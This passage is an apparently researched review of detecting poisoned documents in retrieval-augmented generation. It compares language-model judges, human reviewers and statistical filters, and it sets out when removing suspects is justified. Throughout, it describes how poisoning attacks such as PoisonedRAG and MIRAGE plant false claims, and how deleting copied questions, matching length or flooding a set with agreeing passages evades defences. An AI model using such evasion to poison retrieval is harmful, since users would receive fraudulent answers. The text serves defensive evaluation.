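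Students found misspellings much more easily when they knew to look for them. More than half couldn't tell which of two long papers contained misspellings, but nearly everyone who looked for them in a single paper found the right paragraph. A human reviewer may therefore benefit from a list of signs, much as a language model does better with a specific instruction. By contrast, most students who chose a paper in the biblical style test noticed that something was wrong with it, but few could find the altered paragraph.

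Peer review differs from a search for poisoned documents in ways that limit the comparison. The changes were meant to raise a paper's score rather than plant a false answer to a user's question. The two papers were also nearly identical, so students could compare them line by line. A reviewer with ten separately written pages about a hotline can't do that, though the pages are shorter and a wrong phone number is a clearer error than an odd synonym.

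### Agreement about answers is a different matter

Some papers on poisoning report that language models agree closely with people, usually about whether an attack succeeded, meaning whether the system's answer repeated the planted claim. This isn't evidence that models and people find the same documents suspicious.

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini's decisions about attack success with human labels on TiEBe. The two sets of decisions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 for every type of attack with a score. For yes-or-no labels, this measure is

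cosine similarity = successes both counted / √(model's successes × human's successes).

The score has no correction for chance. About three quarters of MIRAGE's attacks succeeded on TiEBe once the retriever had selected the document, so a judge that called every attack a success would score about √0.75, or 0.87. GPT-5 mini scored 0.96, which is clearly better, but the gap is smaller than it seems from the raw score alone. The score for DIGA is a perfect 1, but the model counted no successes for it, so the formula divides zero by zero and the 1 must be a convention.

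Judging whether an attack succeeded is also easier than judging which document is suspicious. Chen and colleagues gave their judge the question, the correct answer, the planted document and the system's answer, so it mainly had to compare texts. A judge that looks for suspicious documents has to find the planted one without knowing the correct answer.

The MIRAGE paper contains no comparable check of the Stealthiness Rank against human opinion. Its last appendix adds five experiments, on topics such as the number of correct documents in the collection and the choice of retriever, but none involves people rating suspicion. The paper therefore offers no human data to support the claim that human reviewers can't distinguish MIRAGE's documents from clean ones.

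Other papers also use model judges only to decide whether an attack succeeded. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful when a model decides that the answer adopts the planted claim. Its comparison of five attack methods lists stealth evaluation as "Not reported" for all five. In *SilentRetrieval*, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus reached a kappa of 0.81 on attack success, which measures their agreement with each other rather than with human reviewers.

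Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, had a model label whether each answer endorsed or rejected the planted claim, and used human evaluation to check those labels. But an answer is a poor guide to whether the model suspected anything. In one experiment, they told a model to look for contradictions among the retrieved documents and ignore anything suspicious. The share of answers that endorsed the planted claim fell from 34% to 24%, but in the remaining cases the model often noticed the contradictions and endorsed the claim anyway, and a label for the answer would not show that it had noticed them.

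### Ranking the same documents

None of the experiments described here had people and a language model rank the same candidates by suspicion. The closest comparison is in *SilentRetrieval*, where a GPT-4 filter caught 14.2% of the fluent poisoned documents and human annotators flagged 14.7%. For the garbled documents, the filter caught 89.3% and the annotators flagged 83.3%. The paper gives no false-positive rate for the filter, and the two tests may have used different documents, so the similar rates don't show that the filter and the annotators performed equally well. The filter would be better than the annotators if it flagged 2% of clean text, but useless on fluent documents if it flagged 15%.

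People can complete a blind ranking. In another part of their study, Lin and colleagues had students rank four anonymous reviews of a paper, one by a language model and three by people. Reviews by Llama 3.3 70B placed 1.69 on average for relevance to the paper, compared with 2.5 for random ranking. The students judged quality, but the same procedure would work for suspicion.

A direct comparison could use the sets of ten proposed earlier for testing a model judge, as long as people and the model got the same instructions and information. If the people could open the cruise line's website to check a phone number, the model should be able to as well. Otherwise the result would partly measure access to evidence.

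At least two people would have to rank each set independently, so that the model's agreement with them can be compared with their agreement with each other. If two reviewers' rankings have a Kendall's tau of 0.4, a model whose rankings also have a tau of 0.4 with each reviewer's agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. Researchers should calculate agreement separately for sets without garbled text, where it is harder to reach. They should also compare the human and model rankings with the true labels, since people and models can make the same mistakes.

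The main obstacle to comparing human reviewers with the model is reading time. If people ranked the poisoned document first in 30% of sets and the model did so in 20%, detecting that difference reliably would take about 300 sets of ten documents. A typical BioASQ text takes roughly a minute to read, so each reviewer would need about 50 hours. The news pages in TiEBe are more than five times as long, so the same test would take over 250 hours per reviewer.

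## How do simple statistical filters compare?

Simple filters catch garbled documents about as well as a language model judge does, with much less computation. None of the filters in this section checks whether a claim is true. Some still catch fluent false passages, but only through incidental features such as a copied question, an unusual length or several near-identical copies.

### Perplexity

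Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. The table shows the calculation for two short texts, using invented probabilities and counting each word as one token.

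| Text | Probabilities | Average of −ln p | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "please call our hotline" | 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.04 | 2.8 |
| "hotline our please call" | 0.01, 0.001, 0.02, 0.005 | 5.18 | 178 |

The average in the third column is the log-perplexity, which many papers report instead. To turn either number into a filter, an operator measures a sample of clean documents and sets a threshold that about 1% of them exceed. The threshold works only with the model used to set it, because another model would assign different probabilities.

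Chen and colleagues measured the log-perplexity of their BioASQ documents with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025. The median was close to 5.0 for GCG's scrambled tokens and about 1.0 for clean documents. If the logarithms are natural, these are perplexities of about 148 and 2.7. DIGA's garbled text also scored far above the clean documents. A perplexity filter could therefore have caught the two types of poisoned document that GPT-4o mini always recognised, without a separate judge.

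MIRAGE's median was also about 1.0, and its distribution overlapped that of the clean documents. Chen and colleagues call the two statistically indistinguishable. They report the medians and a chart but no AUROC, so perplexity might still separate MIRAGE's documents from clean ones slightly better than chance. That difference would be far too small for a filter that must raise few false alarms.

Perplexity doesn't help detect a false phone number. A model that hasn't memorized the cruise line's real number gives each digit a probability of roughly 0.1, whether the digit is right or wrong, so the genuine page and the fraudulent copy have almost the same perplexity.

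Because perplexity is an average, it can also miss a short garbled passage in a long document. Suppose a page has 400 tokens, of which 380 have an average −ln p of 1 and 20 garbled ones have an average of 7. The garbled tokens raise the page's log-perplexity from 1 to 1.3 and its perplexity from 2.7 to 3.7, which is still lower than that of many honest pages.

### Length, copied questions and near-duplicates

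A length filter flags documents whose word counts are unusually low or high for the collection. It works when researchers write short poisoned passages and put them among long documents. It is of little use in a real collection where unpoisoned pages range from one-line notices to full reports.

A question-containment filter checks whether each document contains the user's question word for word, ignoring case, punctuation and extra spaces. It doesn't need a language model.

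Redundancy filters compare the retrieved documents with one another. PoisonedRAG, the most frequently tested attack, plants five passages for each question that all support the same false answer in similar words. A filter can look for exact copies, documents with very similar numerical representations, or tight clusters, as TrustRAG's first stage does. RAGDefender estimates the number of planted passages and removes that many closely related documents.

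A single fraudulent hotline page has no near-duplicate among the candidates, so a redundancy filter would miss it. The filter might also remove several legitimate pages that carry the same news agency story.

### What the filters cost

Kumar and Sahaym timed their defences on a desktop processor without a graphics card. They report the average time per question, with ten candidate documents for each question.

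| Check | Time per question |
|---|---|
| Exact copies and near-duplicates | 0.4 ms |
| Learned scorer with many text features | 6 ms |
| RAGDefender | 19 ms |
| TrustRAG's first stage | 125 ms |
| RAGuard | 487 ms |
| Perplexity from GPT-2 | 503 ms |
| Contradictions between documents | 7,258 ms |

Question containment and document length are among the learned scorer's features, so either check alone should take at most a few milliseconds. Perplexity takes longer because a language model, here GPT-2, has to process every document. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and would run much faster on a graphics card.

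Munir and colleagues' language model checks take 16 to 19 seconds, more than 30 times as long as the perplexity filter, although their system retrieves more documents and they used different hardware. A blind ranking of ten documents would probably take less time than those checks, but the judge would still have to read every document and write a reason for each document's rank.

More computation doesn't guarantee better results. The slowest check in the table, which looks for contradictions between documents, was also one of the least accurate.

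### Ten defences on four collections

Kumar and Sahaym's October 2026 study, the broadest comparison of these filters, tested ten defences on four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents: Natural Questions, medical abstracts, financial reports, and legal contracts cut into pieces of 150 words. For each of 40 test questions per collection, every defence filtered the same ten retrieved documents.

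Three of the ten defences use the same scorer with different thresholds, so they share one row in the table below. The scorer is a small neural network that the researchers trained on labelled examples. Another defence, DRS, looks for documents whose numerical representations differ from clean ones in directions where clean documents hardly vary. The last two rows are reference detectors that use one feature each. If a more complicated defence does no better than these, its result is not evidence that it uses any other features.

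Each cell gives the miss rate and then the false-positive rate, in percent, for PoisonedRAG passages. The Natural Questions results use the passages PoisonedRAG released, first with the user's question at the top and then without it. The results for the other collections use new passages generated from the published template.

| Defence | Natural Questions, with question | Natural Questions, question deleted | Medical | Financial | Legal |
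|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 100 / 0.5 | 100 / 0.5 | 6.2 / 0 | 100 / 0.5 | 55.1 / 0 |
| RAGuard | 19.1 / 6.5 | 76.3 / 6.1 | 0 / 11.5 | 14.6 / 10.4 | 7.8 / 10.8 |
| DRS | 85.4 / 15.4 | 93.0 / 16.4 | 70.0 / 3.5 | 83.3 / 9.4 | 81.6 / 12.8 |
| TrustRAG's first stage | 0 / 14.9 | 7.0 / 15.3 | 0 / 1.4 | 0.9 / 66.5 | 0.4 / 14.7 |
| RAGDefender | 4.5 / 2.5 | 17.2 / 11.7 | 0 / 5.5 | 8.1 / 11.9 | 33.9 / 2.9 |
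| Copies and near-duplicates | 67.8 / 0.5 | 98.9 / 0.9 | 49.6 / 0 | 78.8 / 15.0 | 34.3 / 0 |
| Contradictions | 93.5 / 45.8 | 86.6 / 38.8 | 100 / 18.5 | 96.1 / 53.2 | 79.3 / 50.7 |
| Learned scorer | 1.5 / 1.0 | 11.8 / 1.4 | 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 1.7 | 0.2 / 5.9 |
| Length alone | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99.2 / 0 |
| Question containment alone | 0 / 2.5 | 88.2 / 2.3 | 0 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 29.8 | 7.7 / 2.9 |

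On Natural Questions, question containment alone caught all of the original poisoned passages and flagged 2.5% of clean documents. After the researchers deleted the copied question from the poisoned passages, it missed 88% of them. It still caught a few because its score also depends slightly on how many of the question's words a document contains.

RAGuard compares how unexpected the two halves of a document are and measures how closely the text matches the question. When the question was deleted from the poisoned passages, RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. The retriever still put 93% of the edited passages among the ten candidates, down from 99%, so the deletion hardly hindered the attack.

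A GPT-2 perplexity filter missed every poisoned passage on Natural Questions but only 6% of those in the medical collection. Kumar and Sahaym attribute the difference to the source of the text. The original PoisonedRAG passages are fluent, while the medical passages, which Kumar and Sahaym built from a template, are awkward enough to have high perplexity. The 6% miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how well perplexity would detect well-written medical misinformation.

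A word-count filter that treats shorter documents as more suspicious separated the medical collection perfectly, because the poisoned passages had about 40 words and the clean abstracts were all longer. In the financial collection, poisoned passages tended to be longer than clean documents, so the filter's AUROC was 0.098, far worse than guessing.

The contradiction check did worse than chance on Natural Questions, where it flagged 46% of clean documents but only 6.5% of poisoned ones. It keeps the largest group of documents that don't contradict one another. Five planted passages that agree can easily form that group, and the check then removes the genuine documents that contradict them. A language model that ranks the whole candidate set could make the same mistake if it treats agreement as a sign of truth.

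TrustRAG and RAGDefender held up better when the question was deleted because they look for passages that resemble each other, and the five passages still did. But TrustRAG also removed two thirds of the clean financial documents, possibly because financial reports repeat a lot of standard wording.

Kumar and Sahaym had rebuilt most of the defences themselves, so they also ran the released code of TrustRAG and RAGDefender on the original passages. With ten candidates per question, TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages that opened with the question and 98.0% of those that didn't. With only the top five documents, it removed 99% of the passages that opened with the question. However, all five documents were poisoned for 86 of the 100 questions, and for 84 questions TrustRAG left the answering model with no documents, which stops the false answer but can't supply the true one.

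### When the ordering survives but the threshold fails

The learned scorer ranked altered medical passages well but missed 98.6% of them at its own threshold. Kumar and Sahaym had lengthened those passages to match the clean abstracts. The table compares each filter's miss rate at its own threshold with its miss rate at a threshold that flags 5% of clean documents.

| Filter and passages | AUROC | Missed at its own threshold | Missed at 5% false positives |
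|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, Natural Questions with question | 0.953 | 19.1% | 21.6% |
| RAGuard, Natural Questions, question deleted | 0.758 | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| Learned scorer, original medical passages | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Learned scorer, lengthened medical passages | 0.953 | 98.6% | 32.1% |
| Learned scorer, lengthened and question deleted | 0.483 | 100% | 95.7% |

The learned scorer had picked up the rule that short medical documents are poisoned. Lengthening the poisoned passages lowered their suspicion scores, and nearly all of them fell below the threshold. Most still scored higher than most clean documents, so the AUROC remained high. Kumar and Sahaym call this calibration collapse. Lowering the threshold restores much of the lost detection but also flags some clean documents.

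Removing the length feature from the scorer confirmed the cause. In a separate set of runs, its miss rate on the lengthened passages fell from 98.8% to 2.6%, and its AUROC rose from 0.962 to 0.999. A model built from decision trees missed none of these passages even with the length feature. The failure was therefore partly due to this neural network and would not affect every filter that counts words.

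In the last row, the scorer ranked poisoned and clean documents at random because it had neither the copied question nor the unusual length to rely on. It missed 95.7% of poisoned passages at a false-positive rate of 5%, where guessing would miss 95%. Kumar and Sahaym call this signal collapse, and no choice of threshold can fix it. The edits also weakened the attack in this case, because the retriever selected only 18% of the edited passages.

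The researchers tried to fix both failures by resetting the threshold using clean documents from other questions. For lengthened passages, this lowered the miss rate from 98% to 75% but raised the false-positive rate by about 1.5 percentage points. Where the ordering had broken down, the miss rate changed by only 3 percentage points.

An operator wouldn't notice a calibration collapse from the filter's alarms. The learned scorer flagged no clean documents while missing 98.6% of the poisoned ones, so it would have seemed to be working on an unusually clean collection.

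A filter with a good AUROC can still perform poorly, even with a correctly set threshold, because AUROC averages over the whole suspicion list and an operator acts only on the top. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.806 on the original Natural Questions passages, but it caught no poisoned passages at a 5% false positive rate. In about 19% of pairs, the clean document was shorter than the poisoned one. Those very short clean documents filled the top of the list, so the filter reached its false positive limit before it flagged any poisoned ones.

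The same distinction applies to language model judges. GPT-4o mini caught 1.1% of PoisonedRAG-B documents and flagged no clean ones. It may be unable to tell the two apart, or it may rate the poisoned documents as slightly more suspicious but not enough to answer yes. Yes-or-no labels can't show which explanation is right. Ranking the poisoned and clean documents together could, because a judge that can distinguish them but rarely answers yes would still put the poisoned documents nearer the top.

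### Why published results look so good

In their survey of 21 published evaluations, Kumar and Sahaym looked for features that could make poisoned text easy to detect.

| Poisoned text in the evaluation | Number of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Contained the user's question | 8 |
| Had an unusual length or repeated a fragment | 5 |
| Had neither feature | 2 |
| Unclear from what the researchers published | 6 |

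Of the 15 evaluations that they could classify, 13 used text with an easy cue. A high detection rate in those 13 is therefore weak evidence that a defence can recognise false content. The defences did not necessarily rely on the cue, and TrustRAG's results show that some rely on something else. The evaluation of RAGForensics, which investigates known wrong answers, is one of the eight. Its judge received the user's question as well as the wrong answer, so the copied question may have contributed to its very low miss rate.

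Only one of the 21 evaluations reported any measure of ranking quality, so a poor result in any of the others could come from a bad threshold or a bad ordering. Three evaluations tested passages without the question, but they measured only how often the attack succeeded, not how many clean documents the filter removed.

Easy cues also make thresholds impossible to compare. When a copied question pushes every poisoned document's score close to 1 and every clean document's score close to 0, almost any threshold gives the same decisions. Kumar and Sahaym applied three threshold rules to 26 combinations of collection and poisoned text. In 12 of them, all three rules made the same decision on every document.

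One recommendation is that, before giving any detection results, researchers report how often the poisoned text contains the target question and how many poisoned documents fall within the collection's normal length range (the 5th to 95th percentile). Both can be measured without running a defence. These measures were a fairly good guide to which collections would produce near-perfect results, but they were unreliable for individual cases. In 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence, the miss rate did not change in the direction they predicted.

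The study has other limits. It used one retriever and 40 test questions per collection, and its collections were much smaller than those in many real systems, which hold millions of documents. In 15 of the 16 combinations of collection and attack, the researchers produced the poisoned text themselves from published templates. They also made mistakes when rebuilding other people's defences. For example, an earlier draft reported that DRS flagged 94.5% of clean medical documents because of an error in their version of it. The corrected figure is 3.5%.

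The learned scorer also failed when the researchers simulated an attacker who could test documents against it. It let through 97.7% of the poisoned documents, and the researchers don't recommend it as a defence. They didn't test whether any filter can distinguish poisoned text from an honest correction. They also didn't include a language model judge that ranks or labels documents by suspicion, so the study can't show whether such a judge would beat the filters on the same passages.

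### Checking single words

Averaging over a whole document can hide a few strange words, and one filter avoids this by checking only the words that matter most to the retriever. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, describe the procedure:

1. Measure how strongly each token affects the similarity between the document and the question, and select up to ten of the strongest.
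2. Hide each selected token in turn and have BERT, a small language model, estimate the probability of the original token from the words around it.
3. Average the five lowest probabilities.
4. Remove the document if the average is less than a tenth of the usual figure for clean, relevant documents.

A language model can guess many hidden words in ordinary prose fairly easily. If "tablets" is hidden in "the patient took two tablets a day", the model will still consider it likely. But it can almost never guess a random word that someone inserted to attract the retriever. On Natural Questions, the five lowest probabilities averaged about 29% for relevant documents and 0.02% for poisoned ones.

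Kim and colleagues tested GMTP on three attacks, three collections and two retrievers, and it removed at least 96% of the retrieved poisoned documents in every combination. A GPT-2 perplexity filter did equally well on two of the attacks, which use obviously scrambled words. The third attack inserts words that read more naturally, and the perplexity filter removed between 2% and 87% of its poisoned documents, depending on the collection and retriever. GMTP was also about 20% faster than the perplexity filter.

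The BERT-based filter's false-positive rate was about 5% or lower, but some of the documents it removed were important. With one of the retrievers on MS MARCO, a standard measure of search quality fell by a quarter when there was no attack, from 0.515 to 0.386. The perplexity filter reduced it only to 0.505. Relevant pages often match a question because of a rare name or technical term, which BERT also predicts poorly.

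GMTP is built for text with inserted words. When a PoisonedRAG document contained only one such word, the filter's removal rate fell to between 50% and 70%. Kim and colleagues did not test GMTP on naturally written false passages and expect it may struggle with them. GMTP therefore improves on the perplexity filter for documents with scrambled or oddly chosen words, but it doesn't address the fluent hotline page with a wrong number.

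Their results also show that one attack name can cover quite different attacks. Their perplexity filter removed 99.6% of the PoisonedRAG documents on Natural Questions, whereas Kumar and Sahaym's removed none. Both filters used GPT-2. The thresholds differed, but the main reason is probably that their study used a version of PoisonedRAG with 30 optimised tokens that read as gibberish, while Kumar and Sahaym used the version that opens with a normal question.

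### Three kinds of reviewer on PoisonedRAG

PoisonedRAG is the only attack that has been tested in some form against a blind judge, human annotators and a string match. The judge's results come from Chen and colleagues, the annotators' results from *SilentRetrieval*, and the string match and perplexity results from Kumar and Sahaym.

| Reviewer | How the poisoned text looked | Poisoned documents caught | Clean documents flagged |
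|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, blind ranking | A question, then a long fluent document | Average place 5.10 to 5.79 of 7 | No clean documents in the test |
| GPT-4o mini, yes or no | A question, then a long fluent document | 1.1% | 0% |
| Human annotators | Visibly clumsy passages | 56.7% | 7.3% |
| String match | The user's exact question, then about 30 words | 100% | 2.5% |
| String match | About 30 words, question deleted | 11.8% | 2.3% |
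| GPT-2 perplexity | The user's exact question, then about 30 words | 0% | 0.5% |

The three studies built their poisoned text differently, so their results can't support the ranking the table suggests, in which a string match beats people and people beat a language model. Chen and colleagues had a capable model rewrite a whole genuine document and then put a question at the top. The passages in *SilentRetrieval* were clumsily written, which probably explains many of the annotators' flags. Kumar and Sahaym used short passages from the attack's creators.

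Another difference is that the string match used the user's question, which Chen and colleagues' judge did not have. A string match might have missed many of their documents too, because the question at the top of them was not the user's own.

The rough AUROC for yes-or-no flags puts these results on a common scale, though the texts differ. The string match scores 0.99, the annotators 0.75 and GPT-4o mini 0.51. The string match's lead comes almost entirely from one line of text, the question. Deleting that line lowers its score to 0.55, about the same as the annotators' 0.54 on the fluent documents in *SilentRetrieval*.

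The perplexity row helps explain why a judge could overlook that line. A question at the top of a passage is ordinary English and doesn't make the document look strange when read alone. The question becomes suspicious only when compared with the user's identical one. Even then, a judge may need instructions on what to look for, as the general language model filter in *CamoDocs* apparently did.

The test proposed earlier, with sets of ten documents, would compare the reviewers fairly if it also included the filters and used Kumar and Sahaym's Natural Questions passages, with and without the opening question. If a reviewer ranked the passage near the top only when the copied question was present, a string match could do the same with much less computation. If it still ranked the passage near the top without the question, it would be detecting something the string match cannot.

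## When can a ranking be used to remove documents?

A ranking always puts some document first, even when every candidate is clean. If an operator removes the top suspect for every question and poisoning is rare, nearly all the removed documents will be clean. To justify a removal, the operator needs to know how likely the top suspect is to be poisoned, which a ranking doesn't provide.

### One poisoned document in ten thousand

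Suppose users ask a travel assistant 1,000 questions, and the retriever returns ten candidate documents for each. One question, about the cruise line's hotline, has a single poisoned candidate, which the judge ranks as most suspicious 90% of the time. The other 9,999 candidates are clean. Removing the most suspicious candidate for every question deletes 1,000 documents, of which an expected 0.9 are poisoned and 999.1 are clean.

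A more accurate judge would hardly help, because 999 of the sets contain no poisoned document and even a perfect judge would delete a clean document from each of them.

A yes-or-no filter doesn't have to remove a document from every set. With 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, it would catch the same 0.9 poisoned documents and raise about 100 false alarms. A third option is to check first whether the set as a whole looks poisoned, and to remove the most suspicious document only if it does. The last row of the table assumes that this check has the same recall and false-positive rate as the filter, and that its errors are independent of the judge's.

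| Rule | Poisoned documents removed | Clean documents removed | Share of removals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always remove the top suspect | 0.9 | 999.1 | 0.09% |
| Yes-or-no filter on each document | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Check the set, then remove the top suspect | 0.81 | 10.1 | 7.4% |

Some real checks on whole sets raise many more false alarms than this. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind MIRAGE) describes a check called TRACE. It finds the words in each retrieved document that most strongly influence the answering model, and raises an alert if the same words recur across several documents. In a balanced setting, it caught about 88% of poisoned sets and flagged 13% of clean ones. A stricter setting flagged 7.7% of clean sets.

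If one question in 1,000 were poisoned, the balanced setting would produce about 150 false alerts for every true one. Chen, Chen and colleagues also warn about base rates. They recommend using TRACE as a first screening step and advise against letting it block documents by itself.

Many of TRACE's false alerts occur because clean documents agree on the correct answer. In about 40% of the false alerts, the words TRACE singled out matched that answer. On 17 questions for which at least three clean documents supported the correct answer, TRACE raised a false alert in 39% of runs.

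### The cost rule

Whether a 7.4% chance of poisoning justifies removal depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a document is poisoned, and let c be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a wrong removal. If a wrong removal costs 1, keeping the document has an expected cost of p × c, and removing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Removal is at least as good when p × c ≥ 1 − p, which gives

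p ≥ 1/(1 + c).

If the two mistakes are equally bad (c = 1), the operator should remove a document only when it is at least 50% likely to be poisoned. If missing a poisoned document is 20 times as bad as removing a clean one (c = 20), the threshold falls to 1/21, or 4.8%, and only the last rule in the table meets it. Using the yes-or-no filter would be justified only if c were at least 111, and always removing the top suspect only if c were at least about 1,110.

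Kumar and Sahaym, who credit this rule to Elkan, tested it on their learned scorer. On lengthened legal passages, replacing a fixed threshold of 0.5 with the rule's threshold reduced their measure of total harm per 1,000 questions from 4,195 to 2,585. Applying the rule to RAGuard's scores on the same passages reduced harm from 18,460 to 3,915, but the false-positive rate was so high that they regard the result as shutting documents out rather than detecting poison.

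The rule assumes that mistakes do the same harm for every document, which is often untrue. Removing one of nine pages that give the cruise line's real number does almost no harm, but removing the only page that gives it leaves the user without the answer.

It also assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that about 20% of documents with a score of 0.2 are poisoned. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their scorer on candidates of which 34% were poisoned, then used it where the share ranged from 9% to 75%. A scorer calibrated on a test collection like theirs would greatly overstate the risk in a real collection with one poisoned document in ten thousand.

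### Why first place is not a probability

Suppose a fraction q of questions have one poisoned candidate document and the rest have none, and the judge ranks the poisoned document first with probability h. The top-ranked document is then poisoned with probability q × h. With h = 0.9, this is 0.09% if one question in 1,000 is affected and 9% if one in ten is. The judge returns the same kind of ranked list either way, so the ranking alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

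Always removing the top suspect becomes worthwhile once about 5.3% of questions have a poisoned candidate if c = 20, or 56% if c = 1. An operator would rarely know that so many questions were affected, except perhaps during an attack.

These are averages over all sets, and individual sets differ. The top suspect might be a page of scrambled tokens in one set and an unpoisoned page with slightly stiff prose in another. Both rank first, although the scrambled page is far more likely to be poisoned. Averaging rankings over shuffles makes the order more stable but still doesn't show how likely each document is to be poisoned.

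An operator can estimate the probability that the top-ranked document is poisoned by running the judge on labelled sets, most of them clean, and counting how often it is. Asking the judge for a score as well would distinguish a scrambled page from a stiffly written one. The scores also need to be checked against labelled sets, and rechecked whenever the documents change, because a score threshold can stop working even if the ranking remains good.

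### When most of the candidates are poisoned

If seven of the ten hotline pages are fraudulent and give the same number, a judge that ranks pages by how much they disagree with the others will rank the three genuine pages as the most suspicious. Deleting the top-ranked page then removes a genuine page and raises the poisoned share from 70% to 78%.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) measured a similar failure in detectors that check whole sets of documents. One detection score measures the gap between the retriever's relevance scores for the documents, and another measures their spread. The system declines to answer if a detection score exceeds a threshold that 1% of clean sets would exceed.

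On HotpotQA with one planted document per question, both scores had an AUROC of 0.999, and each stopped 59 of the 60 attacks that would have worked. With five planted documents, the AUROC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, and neither score stopped any of the 96 attacks that would have worked. All five documents retrieved for each question were planted, so there was probably no contrast left to detect. Even with a threshold that allowed 20% false positives, no detector in the study stopped more than 4 of the 96.

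A third score, based on the weakest match in each set, fell to an AUROC of 0, meaning it rated every clean set as more suspicious than every poisoned one. Reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 1, but Dahal and Xiong declined because that would have fitted the detector to an attack they had already seen.

Agreement between answering models is no more reliable as a sign of truth. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave the same five documents to three language models from different companies. If their answers disagreed, the system discarded the document it ranked least trustworthy and retrieved again. The table shows results for 100 questions from Natural Questions.

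| Poisoned documents among five | Planted answer given | Agreement between models | Questions on which the system discarded a clean document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The models agreed most when every document was poisoned and nearly every answer was wrong. The system discarded clean documents most often when there was no attack, because the models phrased the same fact differently and the system treated the different wording as a conflict.

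Checks against a majority of sources have the same weakness. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) compares numbers in government documents, such as benefit rates, with the value that most sources give. It reports detecting 83% of altered claims when up to a third of the sources were poisoned. Detection rose to 87.5% when half or two thirds were poisoned, but only because the sources disagreed more. In those cases, the check could flag the correct value instead of the false one.

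A judge needs evidence from outside the set, such as the number on the cruise line's own website. Comparing the candidates more carefully won't help, because most of them support the false claim.

### Clean documents lost to TrustRAG

TrustRAG, the cluster-removing defence, shows how much harm automatic removal can do. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, tested it with and without an attack.

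| Collection | Clean documents removed, no attack | Correct answers, no attack | Clean documents removed, PoisonedRAG attack | Poisoned documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 20.5% | 74.2% | 55.2% | 5.9% |
| MS MARCO | 47.2% | 90.6% | 67.3% | 7.9% |
| HotpotQA | 33.1% | 86.5% | 68.6% | 1.6% |

Cheng and colleagues tested TrustRAG against four attacks on three document collections, and it removed between 52% and 74% of clean documents. With no attack, RAGuard removed 2.5% to 6.3% of clean documents from the same collections, and the system answered at least 99.8% of questions correctly. Cheng and colleagues developed RAGuard, so they had an interest in the outcome of this comparison.

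The damage from removing clean documents depends on whether a document with the answer remains, so the false-positive rate is a poor guide to it. TrustRAG removed more than twice as large a share of clean documents on MS MARCO as on Natural Questions, yet the system gave more correct answers on MS MARCO.

*GuardRAG* (2026) describes another defence that removes clusters, and one of its examples shows how badly removal can fail. Of the ten retrieved documents, five were poisoned and named the wrong county, four were clean and named the right one, and one was irrelevant. The nine relevant documents were so similar that the system put them in a single cluster and deleted it. This removed every poisoned document but left the answering model with only the irrelevant one.

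Removing documents can also do very little harm if the collection repeats the same information. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches a whole collection before use and removes groups of at least three very similar documents. In a test on the 2.68 million documents in Natural Questions, including 500 planted by PoisonedRAG, its false-positive rate was only 1.8%. At that rate, it removed about 48,000 clean documents to catch about 450 planted ones, so fewer than 1% of the removed documents were planted.

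The attack's success rate nevertheless fell from 88% to 12%. The retriever found a relevant document for 52.2% of ordinary questions both before and after the removal, presumably because other documents contained the same facts. With TrustRAG, that share fell to 39.4%.

CleanBase's removals are justified if leaving in a poisoned document does at least 107 times as much harm as removing a clean one. That ratio is plausible for a collection with many copies of each fact, but much less so for a company archive with one page per policy. Like other redundancy filters, CleanBase would also miss a single fraudulent hotline page.

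### What else a ranking could be used for

Removing documents is the riskiest use of a suspicion ranking. The table compares it with three others.

| Use | Result if the top suspect is clean | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | The answering model loses a clean document | The probability of poisoning at a realistic base rate, and answer accuracy with no attack |
| Lower weight | A clean document has less influence | Answer accuracy with different numbers of poisoned documents, including none |
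| Human review | A reviewer spends time on a clean document | How many documents reviewers read per poisoned one found, and how often they are wrong |
| Tracing a known wrong answer | An investigator tests the wrong document first | How many suspects must be tested to find every document responsible |

Automatic removal requires a very low false-positive rate. With one poisoned document in 10,000, 90% recall and c = 20, the rate must be at most 0.18%. At c = 1, the limit falls to 0.009%. To show with 95% confidence that a filter meets these limits, researchers would need to test about 1,700 clean documents for the first and 33,000 for the second, with no false alarms. Withholding a document from one answer is safer than deleting it from the collection, because a deletion affects every later question.

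Answer tests should count the errors that removal introduces as well as those it prevents. In Dahal and Xiong's test of an adapted TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one planted document, the planted answer disappeared from 20 responses but appeared in 20 others. After reading those responses, they confirmed 16 preventions and only 6 new errors, because many of the new mentions rejected the planted claim. TrustRAG therefore reduced errors, but by less than the number of attacks it prevented.

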